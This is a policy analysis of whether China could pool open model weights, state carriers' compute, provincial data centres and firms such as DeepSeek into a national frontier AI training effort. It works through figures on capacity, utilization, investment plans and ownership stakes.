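Chinese firms already have many of their rivals' weights. According to Jernite and colleagues, 15 Chinese organizations have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since the start of 2025, compared with only four American organizations. American companies publish some models too, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best ones private. Obtaining those weights would require the companies' consent or an order that might not survive in court.

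Moonshot is the clearest case of a leading Chinese developer that still publishes its models' weights. Its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world at release on the overall index of the tester Artificial Analysis, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 5. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, so a rival with a 10-gigabit connection could download them in an hour and a quarter. Running the model is harder, because even a version compressed to 4 bits per weight would need at least 18 H100s just to fit in memory.

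Other firms routinely build on these releases. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, and developers have made over 300,000 variants of them (Zhang, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, 2026). BOE, one of China's largest display makers, built its own industrial model on Chinese open-weight models (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

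Alibaba has been less consistent than Moonshot about publishing its weights. In July it promised to publish those of Qwen3.8, according to Xinhua, but it kept Qwen4-Max closed when it launched on November 16. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that smaller Qwen4 models will follow. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, intends to keep publishing its weights, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai AI conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues.

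China has therefore already gained much of the benefit of pooling weights, so a formal merger would add less there than in the United States. This gives China only a limited advantage over the United States, though, because American labs can download the same weights.

#### What a download leaves out

Graylin and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model may keep its training data and much of its process private. DeepSeek published the distilled Qwen models but not the 800,000 samples used to train them, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to generate their own samples.

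Some Chinese developers share more than that. Along with Kimi K3, Moonshot released a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure. DeepSeek's R1 paper explains the method in detail and, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes, describes two approaches that failed early on. That could save a rival months of work. But a paper includes only the failures its authors choose to mention, while a merged team could look through all of them.

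A firm that has only Kimi's weights can run the model and train it further, but it cannot repeat the original training run or easily work out which design choices made the model succeed. Google's engineers did repeat the training run of Olmo 3, which was fully published.

#### Whether the weights will stay open

In July 2026 Chinese officials talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference that month said the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Graylin doubts the labs will stay committed to openness for as long as they expect.

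On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal has not stopped large releases, since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights three weeks later.

Stricter rules would create a problem for Beijing, because foreigners can download publicly posted weights as easily as Chinese firms can. If the government stopped developers from publishing their best weights, it would also cut off their domestic rivals, unless it set up a private way for the companies to share them. Chinese firms would then have to negotiate for access to one another's best models, as American firms would now.

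## China's state carriers and the national computing network

Chinese developers can download one another's published weights in little more than an hour, but sharing chips is harder. Since 2022 the government has been trying to join the country's scattered data centres into one system that any customer can use. Three state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, do much of this work. They look like the easiest place for the central government to start pooling compute, because it already controls all three.

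### From eight hubs to a national network

The effort began in February 2022 with "East Data, West Computing", a programme to move computing work from China's crowded east to its west, which has more renewable energy and a cooler climate. It planned eight hub regions and ten clusters of large data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares it with the projects of the 2000s that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. In Inner Mongolia, green electricity costs about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and outside air can cool data centres for nearly ten months a year, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

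In December 2023 the government published a plan to connect the sites through a "national integrated computing network", which aimed to cut the delay between hubs to 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025. The network now meets that target, according to *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (Wang and Yang, 2026). A short delay helps a western data centre serve customers on the coast. It matters much less for training one model at several sites, where the capacity of the links is the main limit.

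In April 2026 China's leaders made the computing network one of six national infrastructure priorities, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Schaefer explains in *Forum* that American export controls have pushed China to get more work out of the chips it has, partly by sending jobs to underused data centres. Xia Lixue, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence, told Wang and Yang that China's AI data centres use less than 60 percent of their capacity on average.

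China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, about what 1,000 H100s can do in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official total counts 16-bit operations, as China Mobile's figures do, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies owned six months earlier, but within ChinaTalk's range. The industry ministry aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That requires growth of only about 40 percent a year, so China will probably meet the target early unless it runs short of chips.

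The ministry also announced in September that it can now monitor computing power nationwide. This would help a national project find chips, but it does not give the government control of them. China's planning agency said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. A notice on Shanghai's own scheduling platform invites companies to offer their compute. Those that join must report what they have and normally commit for at least a year (Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026)).

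### Selling, scheduling and training

Reports about the network often confuse a marketplace for spare compute, software that sends each job to a site with free capacity, and a single training run spread across many sites.

China Daily reports that the national platform, a marketplace for compute, has more than 200 suppliers and over 10,000 business users, and is still connecting to platforms in the 31 provincial-level regions. Some companies sell compute in small units, like electricity. One of them, DataCanvas, charges 18 yuan ($2.70) for an hour of computing at 312 trillion operations per second, the full speed of an Nvidia A100. Its customers include students who spend a few hundred yuan. A frontier training run could not use compute bought this way, because it needs thousands of chips that are wired together and free at the same time.

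The scheduling software also works. It finds a site with suitable free chips and sends the job and its data there. Each job usually runs at one site, so the sites don't need to exchange results while it runs. China Telecom's platform, Xirang, can schedule jobs across regions, types of chip and suppliers, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026). But Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told Yang in a separate interview that scheduling across different chips is especially difficult, and that keeping data in the south when the chips are in the north wastes resources.

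A national project could still use this software almost immediately for two forms of shared access. It could move ordinary customers' work to smaller sites to free a large cluster for training, and it could use scattered chips to generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning.

A single training run is much harder to spread across sites. In the best-documented Chinese test, China Telecom used 1,024 GPUs and 120 kilometres of installed fibre to train a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Training ran at more than 95 percent of its single-site speed, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. But 120 kilometres is only about the distance from Beijing to Tianjin, and a frontier run would use perhaps a hundred times as many chips.

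China Unicom says it has trained models on mixed chips in different regions in "large-scale production scenarios", but its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) does not give the distance between the regions, the number of chips or the size of any model.

Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, has worked on large clusters and the links between them. In 2021 it and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter language model, on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2022 the laboratory launched the China Computing Net, which connected its Cloud Brain cluster to about 20 other computing centres. The laboratory is now working with the carriers and cable makers on long-distance fibre that would join clusters directly. This work is still at an early stage. According to Wang and Yang, an expert panel had approved plans for a demonstration system by June 2026.

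Long-distance links are quickly getting cheaper. Fang Lei, DataCanvas's chairman, told Wang and Yang that the price of a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen in two years from over 1 million yuan a year to between 200,000 and 300,000. Synchronizing a 2-trillion-parameter model with little delay would take about 130 terabits per second, or 1,300 such lines. At the new price, they would cost around $50 million a year, much less than the chips they connected. Finding 1,300 spare lines between two data centers would probably be harder than paying for them.

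### The 98 percent claim

China's boldest claim about training across sites is that computing centres linked by an experimental network achieve 98 percent of the efficiency of a single centre. Liu Yunjie, the network's director, made the claim to a state newspaper, according to Gizmodo's *China launches 34,175-mile AI network that acts like one massive supercomputer*. The network, called the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI) or the Future Network Test Facility, entered service in December 2025 and links 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of optical lines.

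The network's best-documented result is the transfer of 72 terabytes of data from a giant radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The distance was 1,000 kilometers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km*. The average speed works out to 100 gigabits per second, which is far too slow to synchronize a frontier model after every training step.

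Liu's team also reported no lost data and delays that varied by less than 20 microseconds, even with the network fully loaded (All About Industries' *China tests CENI, its new data highway*). In one demonstration, engineers sent commands to a self-driving vehicle in a factory 500 kilometres away. Steady timing is valuable for remote control, but large training runs also need far more capacity than the team demonstrated in its file transfer.

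There is much less evidence about training. Project leaders said each training step took about 16 seconds for very large models, according to Particle.news' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency*. But the news accounts do not give the size of the model, the number and type of chips, or how many sites took part, so readers cannot tell whether 16 seconds is fast.

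If the 98 percent and the 16 seconds come from the same test, the network added about a third of a second to each step. In that time, a 100-gigabit link could send the gradients of a model with only 2 billion parameters. To match this with a much larger model, the engineers would have had to use faster links, keep the chips working during transfers, or divide the model so that the sites exchanged less data. All of these are possible, but the 98 percent figure is weak evidence that China could spread a frontier run over distant sites and several makes of chip.

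Huawei also advertises more than 98 percent efficiency over long distances, but that figure is for its own optical equipment and does not confirm Liu's.

China could avoid the problem by putting more chips in one place. In October 2026 Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, showed the hardware for a system that can support over 100,000 domestic AI chips. The company plans to connect the system to the national network so that universities and businesses can use it (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*). A cluster of that size would suit a joint run much better than ten smaller ones in different provinces.

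### What the carriers have

The carriers' results for the first half of 2026 give their total AI compute. The table adds a rough conversion to H100s, based on 16-bit operations.

| Carrier | AI compute | Approximate H100s | Largest clusters | Scheduling software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS, including rented capacity | 114,000 | Several with over 10,000 GPUs each | Computing Network Brain |
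| China Telecom | 70.8 EFLOPS | 72,000 | Four with 10,000 GPUs each, of mixed types | Xirang |
| China Unicom | Over 45 EFLOPS | 45,000 | Sites with 10,000 chips | Xingluo |

Together the three carriers have the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of China's official total. Even if they merged all their AI chips without any losses, they would have less compute than Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports a higher total of 118.8 EFLOPS for the company, but that includes partner companies' chips that Xirang can also reach.

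The carriers also have few spare chips. China Telecom reports that 94 percent of its AI compute is in use, and China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) puts the figure at over 90 percent for the capacity in service. These figures may count chips that customers have rented but are barely using. Fang estimates that most customers, apart from companies building foundation models, struggle to use more than 20 percent of their GPUs' capacity for a single purpose. He compares them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. A national project could therefore get more work from the carriers' chips, but it would first have to move or displace paying customers.

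The mix of chips would cause further delay. Xirang supports more than 20 types, and China Unicom's platform works with 30 domestic chips. This flexibility helps with scheduling small jobs, but for a single large run, engineers would have to use only the most common types or get the model working on several software stacks.

All three carriers also develop AI models. China Mobile's Jiutian family includes a 35-billion-parameter model that ranks second in the world among lightweight models on international benchmarks, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 80 times as many parameters as that model. China Telecom has the Xingchen family and says it has built a new generation of very large models, while China Unicom has developed 75 models for industry. None of the three is among China's leading developers, so a national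 project that used their chips would still need a research team from a company such as Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The carriers may matter more for their data centres than for their chips. China Telecom's data centres have a total power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts, and its own AI chips probably need only a few percent of that. The rest supplies ordinary servers and customers' own equipment. In a crisis, Beijing could use the carriers to provide space, power and network connections for a project whose chips came from private companies.

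### Why one owner has three systems

The three carriers are separate companies, all listed in Hong Kong. The state body that oversees them assesses each on its own profit, return on equity and cash flow. A carrier that lent its best cluster to another's training run would lose revenue, while the other might get the credit for the model.

Losing compute revenue would hurt the state carriers because compute is one of their few fast-growing businesses. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's communications revenue fell 5.7 percent, while its revenue from AI computing services grew 130 percent. China Telecom's AI computing revenue nearly doubled. China Unicom's profit fell by more than a third, so it has little reason to give compute away.

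The three carriers also compete for the same cloud customers. China Mobile's public cloud has just entered the top three in China by revenue, and China Telecom's cloud business earned 61.8 billion yuan ($9 billion) in six months. Each carrier has built its own scheduling platform, partly to attract customers. Any of these platforms could in principle manage all three carriers' chips, but the other two would have to give a competitor detailed information about their customers and spare capacity.

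Even the individual carriers are not yet fully unified internally. In 2026 China Mobile created an Office of Computing Power to plan and schedule its resources centrally. China Unicom reorganized under the slogan "One China Unicom" and cut the number of management departments at its headquarters by nearly 40 percent.

The carriers built much of their capacity to rent out. China Mobile has 12 regional AI centres and 1,500 small sites near customers. This layout suits companies that want quick answers from a model, but many of the chips are at sites too small for a frontier training run. The technology also differs between sites. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from a state research academy that helps write the industry's standards, identifies mixed chips in different regions and network bottlenecks as growing constraints on the industry.

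Beijing has overcome the carriers' rivalry before. In 2014 the carriers set up a joint company, now called China Tower, to build and run mobile phone masts. It took over their existing masts about 15 months later, in October 2015. Since 2019 China Telecom and China Unicom have also built and shared a single 5G network. The government can also move executives between rivals. Chen Zhongyue, who chairs China Mobile, previously chaired China Unicom.

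These examples suggest that the carriers would obey a clear order to pool their chips. But masts were easier to share because each company could put its own equipment on them and keep its own customers, whereas a training run would take the chips away from other work. The order would also have to specify which carrier ran the project, how the others would be paid, and who owned the resulting model.

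### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* (Tomás, 2026), domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips. State companies including China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and make sure they were connected (*China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout*, Capacity, 2026).

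Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already predicted this level of investment, about 2 trillion yuan, when they launched guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025. Trivium also compares the plan's roughly $60 billion a year with the $760 billion it expects the largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026.

For the carriers, though, the plan's average of 400 billion yuan a year would be a huge increase in spending. China Unicom expected to invest about 50 billion yuan in 2026, a little over a third of it in compute (China Unicom, 2026). China Telecom invested 32 billion in the first half of the year, including spending on its phone and broadband networks. Even with China Mobile's larger budget, the carriers would have to raise a lot of outside money or spend less on their other networks.

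If the plan goes ahead, it could make a state-led project much more practical, because the carriers' share of China's compute would rise and engineers could design new sites with large clusters and fast links from the start. The 80 percent rule would squeeze out Nvidia and AMD (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). That would make the network less vulnerable to American export controls, but dependent on China's limited chip production. The projected date is 2028, and there may not be enough domestic chips by then (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

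It is unclear how firm the 80 percent rule is. In September the industry ministry published a broader plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030, but China Daily's report on it does not mention the rule.

A rule that favours domestic chips would not necessarily give the carriers a single software stack, because several Chinese companies make AI chips. In November 2026 China Telecom invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers for work including large language model training. It may divide the order among as many as five suppliers, according to Global Times' *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* (2026). Using several suppliers makes sense when chips are scarce, but if the winners use different makes of chip, the new servers will be as mixed as the old ones.

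## Provincial data centres in China

The central government controls the three carriers, but local governments paid for many of China's other AI data centres through investment companies they own. By June 2026 the country had more than 500 AI data centres in use and nearly 400 under construction or planned, according to Huxiu's commentary *全国500座智算中心* (2026), which cites the National Data Administration. To use these centres' chips, a national project would have to deal with provincial, city and county officials, who built the centres for their own reasons.

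### What local officials wanted

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, over 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI data centres, according to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. By the end of 2024, China had more than 500 announced projects and at least 150 finished ones, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that a property slump had added to the pressure to find new investments.

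Data centres also suited the way officials earn promotion. Huxiu's commentary argues that superiors judge officials on money invested, racks installed, petaflops of capacity and progress against the plan. (A petaflop is a thousandth of an EFLOPS, or roughly one H100.) Customers care about other things, such as how reliably the cluster runs and what it costs to produce a million tokens. An official can therefore earn promotion for a centre that has few customers. Dong'e, a single county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan ($220 million).

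Local governments competed for these projects with subsidies, cheap rent, tax breaks and housing, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Western provinces could also offer cheap power, with solar electricity costing as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. The west has more wind and solar power than it can use, and Ma (2026) discusses data centres as an outlet for that surplus in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*. Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen as a national hub, built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one.

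The provinces expected tax revenue and jobs in return, but a data centre needs few staff once it is running. According to The Strategist, Guizhou, an early leader, has not made a profit on its data centres. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports that the province keeps building despite high debts, and that researchers see limited economic benefits.

Since 2023 many local governments have also issued compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's computing bill. Sixth Tone reported that a new data centre in Zhengzhou gave them free to local technology firms. Vouchers bring customers to an empty centre and help companies that pay local taxes. If a national project took over the centre, those companies would lose their cheap computing, and local officials would have to explain the loss.

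Local governments have also invested in the AI industry itself. Tao, Han and colleagues write in *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence* that many have set up funds to support local chip makers and turn them into regional champions. In March 2025 the model developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised money from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, although it is based in Beijing. A national project would have to choose one lab to lead and one or two makes of chip. Cities that had backed other labs or chip makers could lose their investment and the tax revenue they hoped for.

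### How much of the capacity is idle

Estimates of idle capacity cover different things:

| Period | Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To early 2025 | Chinese publications cited by MIT Technology Review | New AI capacity | Up to 80% idle |
| Mid-2025 | Sources who spoke to Reuters | Some data centres | 20–30% in use |
| All of 2025 | CAICT, the state research academy | Hours of AI chip time | 36.8% used |
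| 2026 | A research institute of Inspur, a server maker | Average for AI data centres | About 30% used |
| 2026 | Data cited by JPMorgan | Data centres of all kinds | Up to 80% possibly idle |

The JPMorgan figure is the least useful, because it mixes AI centres with ordinary ones that host websites and company records. An earlier Huxiu commentary, *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), makes this objection and adds that the industry uses at least five meanings of "utilization". One operator may report the share of racks that contain equipment, and another the share of machines switched on. Others measure how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, or how much of the capacity earns money.

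A centre in western China with about 1,000 chips had less than half its racks full, and the installed servers ran at less than 30 percent of capacity. If the racks were meant to hold similar servers, the centre used less than 15 percent of its planned capacity. It cost over 30 million yuan a year to run.

The CAICT estimate probably covers only part of China's chips. CAICT counted about 3.8 billion hours of available chip time in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours. The official total for mid-2025 was equivalent to nearly 800,000 H100s, and most Chinese chips are slower than an H100, so the country must have had far more than 434,000 chips.

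The best sites are short of computing power even though average use is low. Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of the chips in its cloud are idle, and the state carriers have few to spare. A manager at a Shanghai network company told a conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The idle chips may be the wrong kind for customers, or may be available at the wrong time or in the wrong region.

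China's official AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). That is nominally equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. The largest sites are busy and the emptiest ones tend to be small, so applying Inspur's 30 percent utilisation figure to the whole amount would overstate free capacity, at 1.8 million H100s.

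### Why idle chips would add little to a frontier run

The main problem is size. Helen Fang of HSBC said the idle centres tended to be far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (Zhao, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips and a total capacity of 1.59 million petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. If each cluster had exactly 10,000 chips, the 42 clusters would provide 8 percent of that capacity with chips as fast as Nvidia's A100, or 26 percent with chips as fast as its H100. The true share is probably higher, because some clusters are much larger. But a good deal of China's compute is still in places where nobody could train a large model.

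Many of the centres date from 2023 and 2024, when planners expected hundreds of companies to train their own large models. Most companies instead wanted to use or adapt an existing model, which takes fewer chips at a time and works best close to customers. Some centres were out of date before they fully opened. Local preferences also added to the country's mix of incompatible chips.

Remote sites often lack the fibre to move large amounts of data. Tao and colleagues found that new western centres worked more as storage than as computing sites. Remote sites also have trouble hiring skilled staff, and a frontier training run needs engineers on hand to deal with failures every day. Some owners could not finish building. One company stopped work on a centre in Guangzhou because it ran out of money after its shareholders failed to pay in their capital.

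New projects advertise much larger clusters, but the chip counts can be misleading. In July 2026 work began in Qingyang, in Gansu province, on a 5.1 billion yuan ($750 million) centre designed for 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s cost $8.4 billion. At that price, Qingyang's budget would buy a site with the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s. The budget probably covers the building, and tenants will have to supply the chips.

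AI chips are harder to get than data-centre buildings. Huxiu's September commentary estimates that the Chinese chip maker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for domestic AI chips is at least 4.2 million. With supply this short, the chips that counties buy for half-empty centres leave fewer for frontier developers.

Ulanqab, the Inner Mongolian city where Epoch AI's example is located, has been much more successful, partly because it is close to Beijing. Alibaba operates nearly half the city's data centres, and its sites there ran out of capacity after demand jumped in late 2023, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Epoch AI expects the VNET site, which ByteDance may be using, to grow to 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, which would make it larger than Colossus 1. Ulanqab's local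 government helped, but large companies decided what to build and filled the data centres with their own computing work.

### From a province's total to a usable cluster

Suppose a province advertises 60,000 petaflops of AI compute, or about 60,000 H100s. It has 16 sites, the average for China's 500 centres across its 31 provincial-level regions. The largest site has 15,000 petaflops, the capacity that Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, advertises for the first phase of its new centre (Chen, 2026, *Backlash vs boom*). The other 15 sites have 3,000 each. Apart from Jiashan's capacity, all the figures in the table are assumptions.

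| Step | Assumption | H100s left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the advertised total | 16 sites | 60,000 |
| Keep only the largest site | It has a quarter of the total | 15,000 |
| Remove chips that are missing or broken | 20% | 12,000 |
| Keep only the most common make | Two-thirds of the working chips | 8,000 |
| Leave some for hospitals and other essential users | A quarter | 6,000 |

The national project would get a tenth of what the province advertises. It would need about 20 such provinces to match the VNET site in Ulanqab, and their chips would be in 20 different places.

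The result depends mostly on the first cut, which leaves only the largest site. Even if every chip there worked, were of one make and had no other users, the project would get only 15,000. The smaller sites could still serve customers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, as long as each had enough memory to run the model. If half their advertised chips were installed and working, they would supply another 22,500 H100s' worth of compute for this work.

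### Beijing's response

The central government saw the problem early. Liu Liehong, the first head of the National Data Administration, warned local governments in a Communist Party journal against "blind" and disorderly construction. In early 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, began a nationwide review of the industry. In July, Reuters reported that Beijing had also barred local governments from taking part in small data-centre projects. The same month, President Xi Jinping complained that provinces were all choosing AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether every province had to develop these industries.

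Beijing also requires data centres to use at least 60 percent of their capacity, according to The Strategist, and a city whose existing centres are below 50 percent should not get a new large one. China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026) reports that large projects now need national approval before construction and that sites in the national hubs must meet strict targets for utilization and clean power.

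Officials planned a national system for reselling spare capacity to fill existing centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. The national marketplace is now running, but an NDRC spokesperson said in June 2026 that the technology and arrangements for monitoring and scheduling compute still needed breakthroughs. Since November 2025, China has offered electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent to data centres that use domestic chips. The subsidies make slower chips cheaper to run but may also keep inefficient sites open.

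The broadest measure is the campaign for a "unified national market", which aims to stop local governments from favouring local companies. At a meeting on July 30, 2026, the NDRC promised to advance the campaign and to build computing facilities in an "orderly" way, according to the financial news site JRJ. If a company could spend its vouchers in any province, it could rent idle chips wherever they were cheapest. That would help fill empty centres, though it would not combine their chips into one cluster.

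### Can Beijing override the provinces?

Some Chinese experts want the state to concentrate its resources as it did in the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, which produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist who advises the government, argued in 2024 that competition among a hundred AI models had spread computing power too thinly. The Communist Party's leaders control the careers of provincial officials, so they can quickly change those officials' priorities.

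The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022, often cited as proof of how fast Beijing can act, mainly targeted private companies. They had less power to resist than a provincial government that enforces central policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that Beijing halted the share sale of the payments company Ant at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated the private tutoring industry.

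Evidence on Beijing's ability to steer data centre construction is mixed. The eight hub regions received over 80 percent of new computing capacity in 2025, so it has had considerable success, but the hubs include provinces that wanted the investment anyway. Elsewhere, local governments have kept making large plans. In July 2026, a year after Xi's complaint, the town of Shatian in Guangdong announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island. According to one count of city plans for 2026 to 2030, 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities named AI as an industry to develop.

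The utilization rules are also easy to satisfy on paper, because a centre could meet a 60 percent target by reporting how many of its racks are full, even if most of its chips are idle. If Inspur's average is right, a typical centre would fall far short of the target, yet hundreds more centres are on the way.

China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison than the crackdown on technology companies, because several provinces had profited from selling power to the mines. In May 2021 the central government called for a crackdown on mining, and Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan shut most of their mines within about two months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell from about 44 percent in May to zero in July, then returned to 22 percent by September as hidden mines reappeared in the data.

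Pooling would be harder to enforce than a ban on cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors can tell from an electricity meter whether a mine is running, but a local operator told to pool its resources could hand over its worst chips, overstate how many it needs for essential services, or send few engineers. Beijing would first need an accurate inventory, which its new monitoring system might provide if the sites report honestly.

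The task is easier because a frontier run needs only the largest clusters, so central officials could inspect a few dozen sites in person and ignore hundreds of smaller ones. They could also pay for cooperation. If a local government had borrowed all 5 billion yuan for a centre like Jiashan's at an assumed 4 percent, it would owe 200 million yuan a year in interest. Covering the interest for 42 such centres would cost 8.4 billion yuan a year, about 2 percent of the annual spending in the 2 trillion yuan plan.

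Beijing could therefore probably take control of a particular provincial cluster within weeks if the project were a top priority. Persuading every province to stop protecting its own chip makers and model companies could take years, but a single training run would not have to wait for that. At the most valuable sites, such as those in Ulanqab, the local government supplies land and power but cannot hand over the chips, because companies like Alibaba own or rent them.

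## Rivalry among Chinese firms and the state's stake in DeepSeek

The companies that hold China's best chips also employ most of the researchers who could use them. A national project would need these companies, which compete fiercely, to work together. The government's newest tie to one of them is its stake in DeepSeek.

### Who bought into DeepSeek

Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer. When DeepSeek first sold shares, in June 2026, Liang put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) raised, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). There had been speculation that the Big Fund, the state's main investor in chip companies, would lead the round instead. A separate state fund for the AI industry paid 1 billion yuan for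 about 0.28 percent of the company, according to *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026).

State investors played a much larger part in the second round, in October. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), about 27 percent of it from the state, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CITIC Securities and CICC.

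The 27 percent is the state's share of the money in that round, not of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). At that valuation, the state's 28.5 billion yuan bought about 4.6 percent of the company. Including its shares from June, the state now owns about 5 percent. The percentages in the table are rough calculations from the sums paid and the company registry.

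| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Approximate share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 4% |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| China Mobile | – | 8 | 1.3% |
| China Telecom | – | 3 | 0.5% |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| All state investors | 1 | 28.5 | 5% |

Tencent, which trains competing models, therefore owns almost as much of DeepSeek as the Chinese state does.

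The shares give the state very little formal control. In the first round, every investor except the national AI fund had to buy through an entity that Liang controls, give up its voting rights, and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The second round also used a partnership. Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages it, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), so he would normally decide how the partnership votes. The national fund owns its first-round shares directly, but its holding is too small to outvote other shareholders.

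Liang also dictated the terms. 杨 reports that some investors asked for changes but found they could not negotiate, and that they received little information about the company. DeepSeek rejected one investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to buy through such a structure. If Beijing had wanted to run DeepSeek through its shares, it would probably have insisted on better terms.

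### A favoured firm or the core of a national effort?

DeepSeek could plausibly lead a national project. It has a strong research team, it already works with Huawei's chips, and two of the three state carriers now have a financial interest in its success. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted to do only what made its models more intelligent, so a project devoted to one frontier model would fit his plans better than those of a company that also runs a shopping site.

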